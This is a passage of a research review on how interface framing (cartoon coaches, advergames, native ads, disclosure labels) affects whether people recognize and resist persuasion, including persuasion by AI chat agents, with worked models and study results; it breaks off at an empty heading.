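# Interface framing and users' defenses against persuasion by AI agents

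## How people notice and resist persuasion

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think, feel or do by communicating with them. Most adults have learned something about how it works, such as that sellers flatter and that campaigners leave out the other side's best points. They use this knowledge to protect themselves or to get what they want from an exchange. Researchers in marketing and psychology have studied it since the 1990s, mainly in advertising and personal selling. AI agents now recommend products and argue for policies too, and a company can present the same agent as a plain text box, a talking face or a character in a game. A newer question is whether that choice affects how well people notice and resist persuasion.

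Suppose a woman visits a sports shop's website to buy running shoes. An AI agent presented as a cartoon coach greets her, runs a quiz about her training, awards her points and recommends a pair for $160. The shop could have given her the same recommendation, word for word, in a grey text box. The two versions differ only in *interface framing*, which is how the shop presents the agent apart from the content of its arguments. It includes the agent's look, voice, character and labels, and the activity around it. If she thinks that the shop probably earns more on this pair, that is *recognition*, which means noticing in a given exchange that someone is trying to persuade. If the thought leads her to argue back, or to buy the $90 pair she came for, that is *resistance*, which means being persuaded less than she would otherwise have been.

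People who notice a persuasion attempt don't always resist it. A shopper may realize that the coach's quiz is meant to sell her the expensive pair and buy it anyway. She may also notice nothing and leave without it because the coach made a poor case. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish motivated resistance, in which people want to keep their current attitude, from the mere absence of change, which a clumsy message can produce by itself. Researchers therefore look at the *persuasion effect*, the change in attitude or choice that an attempt causes, measured against a comparison group. If 30% of shoppers buy the $160 pair after the coach recommends it, and 18% of similar shoppers buy it with no recommendation, the effect is 12 percentage points.

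### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Most research on how people recognize persuasion starts from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). Friestad and Wright objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Isaac and Calder (2025) write in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the paper has only grown in importance since.

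In the model, the target of a persuasion attempt draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject of the attempt, such as the cushioning, sizes and usual prices of running shoes. Knowledge of the persuader is about this particular shop, including its reputation and apparent goals. *Persuasion knowledge* is what a person knows or believes about who tries to persuade, why and by what tactics, including which tactics work, which are fair and how to respond to them. The persuader draws on the same kinds of knowledge, except that knowledge of the target replaces knowledge of the persuader.

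In rough outline, the persuader draws on all three kinds of knowledge to make an attempt, as when the coach in the example praises the shopper's pace. The shopper compares the praise with what she remembers about selling, and takes it as a compliment if nothing fits. But if she believes that sellers praise customers to get them to spend more, she comes to see it as a sales tactic. Friestad and Wright call this shift the "change of meaning". She can then ask whether the tactic is fair and what it suggests about the shoes and the shop, and choose a response. People also carry such reinterpretations over to later encounters. A customer who has met several salespeople who shared her hobbies may treat shared hobbies as a sales tactic from then on.

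All of this can happen even when the target is wrong. If she mistakes a sincere compliment for a tactic, its meaning still changes for her. Coping in the model also doesn't have to mean refusing. The shopper has her own goals, so she can let the coach find her size, test whether it knows anything about shoes and ignore the rest. She may even trust a seller more after recognising a tactic she considers honest.

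People who correct for a persuasion tactic may correct too little. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied plainly insincere flattery in research summarised by their university (HKUST, 2010). People discounted the compliments when they consciously judged the flatterer, but some of the favourable effect remained.

### When people use what they know

People can have persuasion knowledge without using it. In *Considering Children's Advertising Literacy from a Methodological Point of View*, Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues (2018) call having this knowledge dispositional and using it situational. A child may be able to explain what advertising is for and still play a branded game without realizing that it is advertising. Recognizing a persuasion attempt is situational, so a general quiz about advertising does not measure it.

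Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, examined when people use what they know about persuasion. They argued that people apply this knowledge once they infer that someone may have a motive to persuade them. This inference depends on how accessible the motive is, meaning how readily it comes to mind, and on spare mental capacity, because looking for a motive behind a friendly remark takes effort. A customer talking with a salesperson has to listen, reply and weigh up the product at once, which leaves less capacity for this than a bystander has.

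Several experiments found that when an ulterior motive was highly accessible, both busy customers and unoccupied observers used persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When the motive was less accessible, the busy customers used this knowledge less and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. In an interface, calling an agent a "coach" may make the sales motive less accessible, and a timed quiz may take up the attention a user needs to infer it. These are extrapolations from human salespeople, though, and a slow text chat gives a user more time to think than a conversation in a shop does.

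Some interfaces make people more suspicious. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, asked people to imagine choosing a restaurant whose hygiene grade was sometimes missing. In their first experiment, with 1,811 participants, some saw a modified page from the review site Yelp and others heard a recorded phone call with the restaurant. A missing grade reduced willingness to eat there much more after the call than after the page, and people who heard the call more often remembered that the grade was missing. A pause before the employee declined to give the grade lowered that willingness further. A second experiment, with 905 people, replaced the employee with the Google Assistant, and the pattern held whether the conversation was spoken or written.

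A spoken refusal is blunter than a dash on a web page, so the third experiment used the same sentence in both formats, about a dog walker who had not enabled customer references. The effect still appeared. Gurney and colleagues attribute it to the habits people bring to conversation, where listeners routinely ask why a speaker left something out. Their participants overheard or read other people's conversations rather than holding their own, which in Campbell and Kirmani's terms made them observers with spare mental capacity. A user busy talking to an assistant might be less alert.

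### Resistance and reactance

In a review, Fransen and colleagues group the ways people resist persuasion into avoiding the message, contesting it, processing it in a biased way and strengthening their existing view. People can contest the arguments, the source or the tactic. Dismissing the source takes less effort than answering the arguments because it requires judging only one thing. Warning people beforehand encourages them to argue back, especially if some time passes before the message. Stories provoke less counterarguing, according to the same review, because their persuasive intent is less clear.

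One motive for resisting persuasion is *reactance*, the desire to restore a freedom that one feels someone is threatening, such as the freedom to hold an opinion or to make up one's own mind. Fransen and colleagues report from a meta-analysis of 20 studies that reactance combines anger with counterarguing. People differ in how easily they feel it, and it can arise even when the advice is good for them. In strong cases it produces a boomerang effect, in which people move away from the position that the message recommends. Recognizing a persuasion attempt can trigger reactance. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge*, a study of paid promotion by online personalities, describes how awareness of a persuasive purpose can make viewers feel restricted in what they may think, so that they begin to question the claims. People who notice persuasion can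 also resist it without reactance. For example, someone who worries about being deceived may calmly discount a claim.

### From human persuaders to generative agents

Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) adapts some of their ideas to AI systems that generate their own side of a conversation. In its Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, an agent's knowledge shapes its persuasive behaviour, which in turn shapes the user's response. The knowledge has three parts: self-knowledge (the role and personality that developers give the agent), user-knowledge (its information about the user) and context-knowledge (the topic, the situation and persuasion itself). Experimenters cannot script such an agent line by line, but they can change the information available to it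 and observe how it behaves.

In a first test, 113 people divided resources in scenarios about fitness, nutrition and investment while a GPT-4 chat agent advised them. The researchers measured how far participants shifted their choices toward the agent's advice. Giving the agent more user-knowledge and context-knowledge made it more persuasive, mostly because users thought better of the agent and then of its message. Self-knowledge had no significant effect, perhaps because the sample was small and the personality prompts were weak. The test did not measure the agent's persuasive behaviour, the middle step in the theoretical model, because reliable measures of it do not yet exist.

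The model is mainly about the sender. Embodiment (a visible body or face, usually with a voice), appearance and the user's "persuasion literacy" are part of the surrounding context, which Vonschallen and colleagues advise researchers to vary deliberately or to document and control. The responses listed in the model include attitudes toward the message and the agent, and the resulting change in feeling, thought or behaviour, but recognition of a persuasion attempt is not listed separately. Two agents could therefore be equally persuasive in the model's terms even if users noticed that one was trying to persuade them and never suspected the other.

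### Three ways an interface can raise influence

Interface framing could make an agent more persuasive by *concealment*, by *weakened resistance* or by *added appeal*.

Under concealment, users don't notice the persuasion attempt, so they don't use the defenses they have. For example, a shopper may take a quiz without realizing that it is meant to persuade them. This is the usual worry about advergames, which are games made to promote a brand, and native ads, which are paid advertisements designed to look like the content around them. If concealment is occurring, people randomly assigned to the framed version should recognize the attempt less often and be persuaded more than people assigned to the unframed version. The difference in persuasion should also shrink or disappear once researchers tell both groups about the attempt. Lower recognition alone is not sufficient evidence, because noticing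 the attempt may not have changed how these users responded.

When resistance is weakened, users recognise the persuasion attempt but lack the will or the capacity to resist it. The shopper realises that the coach is selling, but she finds it awkward to turn down such a pleasant character or is too busy with the next question to think of an objection. Users of the framed and plain versions would then recognise the attempt about equally, but recognising it would protect users of the framed version less, and they would probably argue back less.

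Making an interface more appealing does not in itself change users' defenses against persuasion. A clear voice may help people follow an argument, and an attractive character may hold their attention or make the product more appealing. If the framing only adds appeal, persuasion increases by about the same amount whether or not users know of the attempt, and recognition and counterarguing do not change. Users may remember more of the message or like it better.

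A single design can do several of these things. Zarouali and colleagues point out that an advergame can obscure its commercial purpose and also aim to transfer the fun of playing to the brand. Distraction can also interfere at more than one stage. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers failed at the first stage, inferring a motive, but a busy user who has already inferred it might fail to respond to it. Higher ratings of liking are consistent with both added appeal and a weaker will to resist, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two.

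### A simple model of recognition

A short formula helps to keep these possibilities apart:

P = rA + (1 − r)B

P is the average persuasion effect, and r is the share of people who recognise the attempt to persuade them. A is the effect among those who recognise it, and B is the effect among those who do not.

In an invented example, an AI agent shifts users' attitudes by A = 4 points if they recognise the persuasion attempt and by B = 12 points if they don't. With a plain interface, 60% of users recognise the attempt, so the average shift is P = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 points. A playful interface lowers recognition to 20% and changes nothing else, so the same arguments produce an average shift of P = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4 points. In general, P = B − r(B − A), where r is the share of users who recognise the attempt. The 3.2-point gain is therefore the fall in recognition, 0.4, times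 the 8-point gap between B and A.

Other changes produce exactly the same total.

| Invented case | r | A | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interface | 0.6 | 4 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Concealment | 0.2 | 4 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Weakened resistance | 0.6 | 9.33 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Added appeal | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 |

If an experiment measured only attitudes, the last three rows would look the same, each with a gain of 3.2 points. They need different remedies, however, because a notice that reveals the attempt would undo the gain in the concealment row but leave much of the gain in the other two.

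The gap between A and B matters as much as r. If A and B are equal, P is the same however many people notice. Strong reactance can make A negative. With A at −2 and the other plain-interface values unchanged, P falls to 3.6.

### Why survey answers do not give the causal effect of noticing

If we estimate A and B by asking people after a conversation whether someone was trying to persuade them, the gap between those who say yes and those who say no is not necessarily the effect of noticing. The formula still holds for these two groups, since it is only a weighted average.

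The main problem is that people sort themselves into those who notice the attempt and those who do not. For example, 100 users might include 60 who are wary by temperament and 40 who are trusting. Whether or not they notice the attempt, the wary users move 4 points and the trusting users move 12. With the plain interface, all the wary users notice and none of the trusting users do. A survey yields r = 0.6, A = 4 and B = 12, the same figures as before, although noticing has no effect on anyone. If a playful interface then hides the attempt from 40 of the wary users, recognition drops to 0.2, but P stays at 7.2 rather than rising to 10.4. The survey estimate of B falls from 12 to 8 because the group that noticed nothing now contains 40 wary people. Assigning the interface at random does not remove this problem because the interface changes who ends up in each group.

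Timing adds to the difficulty, because people report whether they noticed persuasion only after it has worked or failed. Someone who remained unconvinced may remember the conversation as a sales pitch for that reason. Asking the question can also create the suspicion it is supposed to measure. A comparison group that received no persuasive message had nothing to recognise, so researchers cannot identify the members who would have recognised such a message and use them as the baseline for A.

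Studies of children's advertising literacy have produced conflicting results. Zarouali and colleagues cite some in which children who understood advertising better wanted the products less, some in which they wanted them more, and some that found no relation. They suspect that inconsistent definitions and measures explain the conflict, but differences between the children could also explain it.

Comparing the same people before and after a disclosure brings another confound, the order of the session. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted to users' bodily signals, and the researchers revealed this halfway through each session. Users then rated it less persuasive. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint and the researchers had not measured persuasion knowledge, they could not tell whether awareness or order caused the drop. They call for an experiment that discloses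 to only some participants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used this design and found that revealing a chatbot's persuasive purpose to a random group roughly halved its effect on policy attitudes.

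## Advergames: advertising in the form of a game

An advergame is a game built mainly to promote a brand, unlike a racing game with a billboard beside the track, which is built mainly to entertain. Researchers have run experiments on advergames since the mid-2000s, mostly with children. The results are evidence on whether a playful setting keeps people from noticing persuasion and whether noticing it would have protected them.

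The games are usually simple. *Children's Responses to Traditional Versus Hybrid Advertising Formats* (Verhellen, Oates and De Pelsmacker, 2014) used one for the ice cream brand Ola, in which the player spends about two minutes steering a character on a popsicle down a series of slopes and collecting as many Ola popsicles as possible. In the Korean game used in *Children's Advertising Literacy for Advergames* (An, Jin and Park, 2014), schoolchildren earned points for dragging "Bravo Con" ice creams into an icebox and nothing for plain ice. According to the University of Kansas' *Study* (2014), researchers found 180 food advergames, 145 of them for low-nutrient products high in calories, fat, sugar and sodium.

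Companies sometimes add a notice that their content is advertising. The National Communication Association describes cereal sites with a small-print warning at the bottom of the screen that the page "may contain a product or promotion advertisement". Other sites use an *ad break*, a message reminding children that they are looking at commercial content. A Kaiser study of food sites found ad breaks on 18% of them, according to an article from the Mendoza School of Business.

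### Why a game might weaken defenses

Playing an advergame leaves little attention for asking who made it and why. Campbell and Kirmani found that busy customers had the same difficulty questioning a salesperson's motives. For the same reason, players should also be worse at remembering the brand, and Verhellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who watched an advergame recalled the brands better than people who played it.

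A game's apparent purpose may also mislead players. A television commercial interrupts a program and praises a product, whereas a game offers fun and may never make a claim about the product, so players are less likely to think of the selling motive.

The fun of playing may also persuade. In *affect transfer*, the pleasure of playing carries over to the brand in the game. Players may also mistake leftover excitement for excitement about the product, or come to associate the brand with pleasant images without paying attention to it. *The Gamification of Branded Content* (van Berlo, van Reijmersdal and Eisend, 2021) adds that many advergames reward players for collecting packages and logos, which may train them to pick up the product in a shop.

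Occupied attention and a misleading purpose would work by hiding the advertising, so they should make players less likely to recognize it. Affect transfer can work even when players do recognize it. A girl who knows that Ola made the game may still like Ola more because she enjoyed playing it.

### The 2021 meta-analysis

Van Berlo and colleagues searched for experiments published or circulated up to June 2020 and combined 38 data sets from 29 papers. They expressed each result as a correlation, which is positive if people who played an advergame scored higher than the comparison group.

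| Outcome | Data sets | Participants | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the advertisement | 6 | 1,568 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Memory for the brand or product | 8 | 1,669 | −0.16 | −0.29 to −0.03 |
| Persuasion (brand attitude, purchase intention) | 32 | 5,048 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Choice of the brand or product | 9 | 2,177 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Persuasion knowledge | 7 | 1,721 | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.07 |

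The persuasion knowledge measure covers whether people recognized and considered the intent behind the advertisement, so it mostly measures recognition. The correlation of −0.18 is modest and, with groups of equal size, means that players scored about 0.37 standard deviations lower on this measure than people who saw another kind of advertisement. The persuasion effect of 0.11 corresponds to about 0.22 standard deviations. Results vary a good deal between studies, and the estimated spread implies that roughly one advergame comparison in five would have a true persuasion effect of zero or less.

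Concealment would produce this pattern of lower recognition and higher persuasion. But the averages come from largely different sets of studies, and van Berlo and colleagues did not test whether the games that people were less likely to recognize as advertising also persuaded them more. They also could not tell whether recognition was lower because the games contain few advertising cues or because playing takes up attention.

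The comparison groups also limit what the persuasion results show. For liking, memory and persuasion knowledge, every study compared an advergame with another form of advertising. For persuasion, 49 of the 86 individual results came from comparisons with no brand message, such as a pretest or an unexposed group. Those results show that advergames can persuade, but not that they persuade better than a commercial. The two kinds of comparison did not differ significantly, although the interval for the difference, from −0.03 to 0.11, includes a gap as large as the average effect. Even a direct comparison with a commercial does not isolate the effect of playfulness, since the game and the commercial usually also differ in length, content and how often the brand appears.

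The persuasion effect shrank by about 0.01 for each additional year in the average age of a study's participants, and this held when van Berlo and colleagues included only comparisons with other advertising. The persuasion knowledge model predicts such a decline, because people learn about advertising through experience. Older players may also enjoy simple games less or hold firmer opinions about brands.

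Among the other features that van Berlo and colleagues examined, only letting players interact with the logo, for instance by collecting it, was clearly associated with greater persuasion. This suggests that concealment is not the whole explanation, since handling a logo should make the advertiser easier to notice. The player's sex, playing time, whether the brand was real or invented, and the fit between game and product showed no reliable effect, though some of these analyses had little data.

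### Teaching children to see the advertisement

An and colleagues tested whether a short lesson would help children recognize an advergame. They randomly assigned 129 pupils aged 8 and 9, at a school in a suburb of Seoul, to one of two educational games. In *Co-Co's Adversmarts*, children help a cereal brand build a website while a character explains how each feature makes children like the brand. At the end, they learn that such games are a type of advertising. The other game teaches children about the solar system. All the children then spent five minutes spotting differences between two pictures and about five minutes playing the Bravo Con game.

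Afterwards, 27% of the children who had learned about the solar system said that the ice cream game was a type of advertising, compared with 78.8% of those who had taken the advertising lesson. Some of the children in the advertising lesson may have been repeating what they had just heard. The low figure for the other group is harder to dismiss, because asking directly about advertising would, if anything, make children more likely to say that the game was advertising.

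In surveys, too, many children failed to recognize advergames as advertising. An and colleagues cite a survey of 5,200 Canadian children in which over three quarters called product-centered games "just games". Awareness of the games' commercial nature rose from 18% in grade 4 to only 31% in grade 11. In *Korean children's understanding of social media advergames*, a survey of 556 children aged 7 to 11, half identified such a game as advertising, and older children were more likely to do so.

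The lesson near Seoul had little effect on what children chose. Twelve children in each group picked Bravo Con over competing ice cream brands (18.2% of the taught children and 19% of the untaught). When they chose between kinds of snack, 54.5% of the taught children and 52.5% of the untaught picked ice cream. Average skepticism toward advertising was the same in both groups.

Children in the sample who recognized the game as advertising were more skeptical of advertising than those who did not. An and colleagues infer from a statistical mediation test that the lesson raised skepticism by helping children recognize the game as advertising. They tested and rejected the reverse order, in which skepticism leads to recognition, but that doesn't rule out a third factor, such as a wary temperament.

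The choice results are more informative because An and colleagues randomly assigned which children were taught to recognize the game as advertising. The teaching raised recognition by about 52 percentage points. If recognition had made a child 20 points less likely to choose Bravo Con, the share of the taught group choosing it should have fallen by about 10 points. It fell by less than one point, but with so few children the margin of error is about 13 points in either direction, so a 20-point protective effect remains possible.

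Every child also played the advergame. Without a comparison group that did not play, the experiment cannot show whether the game led any children to choose Bravo Con, a brand they were likely to know already. If it did not, there was no effect for recognition to reduce. Agante and Pascoal found that such games can change choices in *How much is “too much” for a brand to use an advergame*, a study of 104 children aged 6 to 9. Children who played preferred and chose the brand more than those who did not, both immediately and later, and repeated play strengthened these effects. But An and colleagues used a different game, whose effect is unknown.

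### Liking the game and liking the brand

*Effects of prominence, involvement, and persuasion knowledge* (Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and Buijzen, 2012) studied 105 children aged 7 to 12. Children who were more involved in the game liked the brand more, apparently because they liked the game more. They remembered the brand better when it was more prominent. Knowing that the game had a commercial source and was meant to persuade made no difference to how children responded to the brand or the game.

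Van Reijmersdal and colleagues conclude that children who understand an advergame's purpose do not use that knowledge as a defense. This is plausible, but the study had only 105 children. In a sample that size, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.19, which is larger than the average persuasion effect in the meta-analysis. The children's knowledge could therefore have given them some protection that the study was too small to detect.

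A comparison with television supports their reading. Panic, Cauberghe and De Pelsmacker, in *Comparing TV ads and advergames targeting children* (2013), found that children's responses to television commercials depended on their persuasion knowledge, while their responses to advergames depended mainly on their attitude toward the game. Children may therefore apply what they know about persuasion to a commercial but not to a game.

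van Berlo (2020), in *Playful persuasion*, reports an experiment with 98 adolescents aged 13 to 18. They played a mobile game about putting toppings on pizzas, with the Domino's logo, the logo of an invented company called Nonna's Pizza, or no logo. On a seven-point scale, recognition of commercial intent averaged 4.28 with Domino's, 3.33 with Nonna's and 2.76 without a brand. Only Domino's differed reliably from the unbranded game. A logo that players don't know may not work as a sign of advertising, and only 27% of those who played the Nonna's version could later pick out its brand.

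The game did not make Domino's more popular in this experiment. Attitudes toward the company averaged 5.39 among adolescents who played its version and 5.42 among those who played without a logo. Recognition was unrelated to brand attitude or purchase intention, but this isn't evidence of recognition without resistance, because there was no persuasion for the adolescents to resist.

### Advertising breaks

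In *Mitigating the effects of advergames on children* (2011), An and Stern tested an ad break that was in use at the time. They had 112 children aged 8 to 11 play an advergame with no break or with a visual, audio or combined version. No version helped the children recognize that the game was promotional or identify who was trying to persuade them, but the break reduced their desire for the product and their memory of it.

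Verhellen and colleagues later listed this experiment among studies in which persuasion knowledge weakened the effects of advergames, while An and colleagues listed it among studies that found no such link. The second description is closer to what An and Stern measured, because desire fell even though recognition did not rise.

The poorer memory suggests that the break disrupted the game, so that children took in less of the product or enjoyed themselves less. Panic and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added advertising cues to an advergame. The cues did not increase persuasion knowledge, but they weakened the influence of children's liking for the game. The notices may also have made children wary in a way the questions did not measure. Either way, a notice can reduce persuasion without making people more likely to say they noticed the persuasion.

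### Studies in which knowledge mattered

Verhellen and colleagues randomly assigned 125 children aged 11 to 14 to five groups of 25. One group saw a television commercial for Ola, one watched a trailer inviting them to play the Ola game, one played the game, one watched the trailer and played the game, and one saw no advertising. The researchers credited a child with persuasion knowledge if the child could say both who had made the material and what it was for. Afterwards, each child could take a popsicle from a freezer holding three brands.

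The formats did not differ reliably in persuasion knowledge, brand attitude or the popsicle children chose. Persuasion knowledge mattered only among children who had seen the trailer and then played the game. Those without it rated Ola 3.72 on a four-point scale, while those with it rated Ola 3.25. This is weak evidence that persuasion knowledge protects children, because the comparison is one of four, it involves at most 25 children, and the test of whether the effect of knowledge differed between formats was not significant.

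A critical attitude toward advertising may protect children better than understanding its intent does. Vanwesenbeeck, Ponnet and Walrave showed 780 young people aged 10 to 14 a five-minute video of a game containing advertisements (*Young adolescents' advertising literacy and purchase intention in social network games*, 2017). Those who were more critical of the advertising had lower purchase intentions, whereas understanding its intent was only partly related to purchase intention. Similarly, in the Korean survey, recognition and skepticism interacted in predicting whether children wanted to visit the advertised store. A child who knows that a game is advertising but sees nothing wrong with advertising has little reason to resist it. These are only associations, though, and children may be more critical of a product's advertising because they don't want the product.

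*Children and advergames* (2017) reports the opposite relation for persuasion knowledge. Among 279 children aged 10 to 12, those with more of it were more inclined to buy the product after playing. Children who like a brand may pay closer attention to how it advertises, which would produce this result even if knowledge doesn't make children want the product. Learning about advertising tactics may also lead some children to admire them. Van Berlo mentions a media literacy course after which boys were less critical of covert advertising than before.

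### Missed recognition or failed resistance?

Evidence from the meta-analysis, the untaught children near Seoul and the surveys is fairly strong that children often miss the advertising in advergames. To establish that missing it also makes the games more persuasive, an experiment would have to show that raising recognition reduces persuasion. An and colleagues raised recognition, but choices stayed the same, and An and Stern reduced desire for the product without changing recognition.

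One reasonable interpretation is that An and colleagues' taught children, and the 105 children whose persuasion knowledge made no difference, recognized the advertising but did not resist it. Both results depend on finding no effect in a small sample. The evidence for affect transfer is more consistent, because van Reijmersdal, Panic and their colleagues, as well as *Children and advergames*, all link liking for the game to responses to the brand. However, liking is hard to assign at random, and a child who already loves ice cream may rate both the game and the brand highly. *Children and advergames* partly addresses this by measuring brand attitudes two weeks before play, and it still found that children who liked the game more shifted more in the brand's favor.

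### Adults

If the age trend in the meta-analysis held, an effect of 0.11 among 12-year-olds would be close to zero among people in their early twenties. That is a rough extrapolation from rounded figures, and there were fewer data sets on adults than on children. Of the seven data sets on persuasion knowledge, five came from children with average ages between 8 and 13, and two from a single paper on adults. Van Berlo and colleagues note that the adults in that paper liked advergames less than video commercials, while an experiment with children found the reverse. Affect transfer may therefore help advertisers less with adults.

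Adults can miss the advertising too. Evans and Hoy (2016), in *Parents' Presumed Persuasion Knowledge of Children's Advergames*, cite earlier work in which parents failed to identify advergames accurately even after getting a definition and examples. In their experiment, 202 parents of children aged 7 to 11 played a Pop-Tarts game for three minutes. Some saw a line of text below the game, "Hi kids! This game is an advertisement", and some also heard it. About half had to remember a 13-digit number while they played.

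Parents who got a label scored 9.0 on recognition of the game's selling and persuasive intent, on a scale from 2 to 14, compared with 8.1 for those who got none. Adding sound to the label's text did not raise scores further. Among parents asked to remember a number, the half who struggled most scored 7.1, compared with 9.1 for parents not given the memory task. This fits the idea that people are less likely to recognize persuasion when their attention is occupied, but the parents Evans and Hoy selected for struggling most may have differed from the rest in other ways.

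Neither the label nor the memory task changed parents' attitudes toward children's advergames. The experiment shows that a label can help adults recognize an advergame, but not whether it helps them resist one, because Evans and Hoy did not measure whether the parents wanted to buy Pop-Tarts.

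## Native ads: advertising that looks like news

A native ad on a news website looks like an article, with a headline, a photograph and several paragraphs of text, often in the same typeface as the journalism around it. Michelle Amazeen explains in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* that a small label may be the only thing that sets the ad apart. Publishers word that label in many ways, from "paid advertisement" to "partner content". *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) cites a count in which 92% of the most-visited online news sites carried native ads in 2015 and 2016.

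Readers usually recognize an ad by its appearance, such as a boxed product and slogan at the edge of the page. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, warns in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* that publishers can now cheaply match an ad to the style and layout of its surroundings, which hides these signals. *Native Advertising and Endorsement* argues that this may mislead people because they don't apply their usual skepticism toward advertising and because they give the ad the authority they would normally give to editorial content.

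Native ads gain appeal by borrowing the authority of news. Unlike the fun of an advergame, this appeal should disappear once readers recognize the ad, because a reader who knows that a bank paid for an article has little reason to credit it with a journalist's independence.

Readers can also work out from the content that they are reading an ad, for instance because the article keeps praising one bank. *Native advertising in a mobile era* (Amazeen, 2021) describes a model by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans in which people recognize covert advertising from a label, from features of the message and its context, or both. Readers need the label more when an ad closely imitates a news story.

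### The steps from label to resistance

A label protects a reader only if she sees it, understands that it means paid advertising, applies it to the article in front of her and judges the article more critically as a result. Losses multiply across these steps. If, hypothetically, 60% of readers see the label, half of those understand it and half of those who understand it apply it to the article, only 15% recognize the ad through its label. A "Sponsored" tag in an AI shopping assistant, or a notice that a campaign message comes from an AI, depends on the same steps.

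The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* summarizes two experiments in which Wojdynski and Evans studied the early steps. In one, 242 people viewed a page with two stories, an editorial article and a native ad that quoted an executive of an invented company. The ad came in twelve versions, combining four wordings of the label with three positions on the page. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified it as advertising. Participants were seven times as likely to do so when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is imprecise because so few people recognized the ad. If equal numbers saw the clear and the vague wordings, about 15 of the 17 saw a clear one and 2 saw a vague one.

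In the other experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eye movements. 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the bottom. Readers may start at the headline and skip whatever is above it. In both experiments, readers recognized the ad more often when the label was in the middle, and Wojdynski and Evans found that visual attention helped explain the effect of position. The FTC had recommended putting the label at the top of the page for native ads in print.

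However, many readers looked at the label without recognizing the article as advertising. Only 17% of readers in the eye-tracking experiment identified it as an ad, while about 63% looked at the label, assuming each label position had equal numbers of readers. So at most about 27% of those who looked at the label recognized the ad.

Some of the others may not have understood the wording, and some may have thought it referred to something else on the page. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite an earlier experiment in which adding the sponsor's logo to a label helped readers recognize the article as advertising, but also made them more likely to mistake the label itself for a display ad (a conventional banner or boxed advertisement).

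Evidence conflicts on the last step, acting on the label. Wojdynski and Evans found that recognizing an ad generally led to more negative evaluations. In *To disguise or to disclose?*, an online study of 290 people, readers who recognized the label understood better that the article was advertising, but they were no more critical of it and evaluated it no differently. They resemble the children in the advergame study whose persuasion knowledge did not affect how they responded to the brand.

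### How much a better label helps

Amazeen and Wojdynski tested label designs on a representative sample of 800 US adults in early 2017. Most participants read a 515-word native ad about mobile banking, sponsored by Bank of America and shown on a page from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. They randomly varied the label's wording, its visual prominence and whether the bank's logo appeared beside the label. A smaller group read the same text with a reporter's byline and a display ad.

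Afterward, participants said whether the page had contained any advertising, and those who answered yes explained where they had seen it and why they thought it was advertising. The researchers counted people as recognizing the native ad only if their answers referred to the article or the whole page. By this measure, 9% recognized it.

| Feature of the label | Share who recognized the ad |
|---|---|
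| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Small, light gray text | 5.5% |
| Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| No logo | 6.6% |
| Sponsor's logo | 10.5% |

Amazeen and Wojdynski assigned the labels at random, so these differences are good evidence of what each feature does, although the result for the logo was less certain. The most explicit wording more than tripled recognition compared with "partner content", but about seven in eight readers still missed the ad. A large red label with explicit wording and a logo presumably did better than any one feature, but the paper gives rates only for single features. In a separate eye-tracking test on computers and smartphones, FTC staff also concluded that changing a label's wording, position, size and color may help people recognize ads. Some publishers have done the opposite,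 toning down their labels because advertisers found them too recognizable, according to Mara Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising*, which Amazeen and Wojdynski cite.

The 9% is probably too low. Amazeen and Wojdynski point out that a person asked about "advertising" may think only of display ads. Across the whole sample, 48% said there was some advertising on the page, so many people suspected or noticed something commercial without connecting it to the article.

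Readers who recognized the ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who missed it and 4.39 among those who saw a display ad. Recognizing the ad may have lowered trust in the publisher, but recognition was not randomly assigned. Younger and better-educated people were more likely to recognize the ad. Those who did also felt warmer toward journalism in general, at 60 on a 100-point scale compared with 51. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot an imitation appreciate real journalism more. People who already cared about journalism may also have read the page more closely and been harder on a publisher that sold space to a bank. The results do not cover readers' opinions of Bank of America, so they cannot show whether recognition made the ad less persuasive.

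Native ads are harder to recognize on small screens. Amazeen later randomly assigned people to a phone or a desktop computer and told some to read carefully because they would be asked about the article's author and source. More motivated readers were more likely to recognize a native ad, but motivation did not make up for the greater effort of reading on a phone. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers had a similar difficulty.

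Readers may also have become better at spotting native ads since these experiments. *Blending In or Standing Out?* (2025) describes "native ad blindness" on social media, in which users scan quickly and recognize ads from minimal signals. But a native ad written as a long news article may offer fewer signals than a sponsored post in a feed.

### Clicks and persuasion

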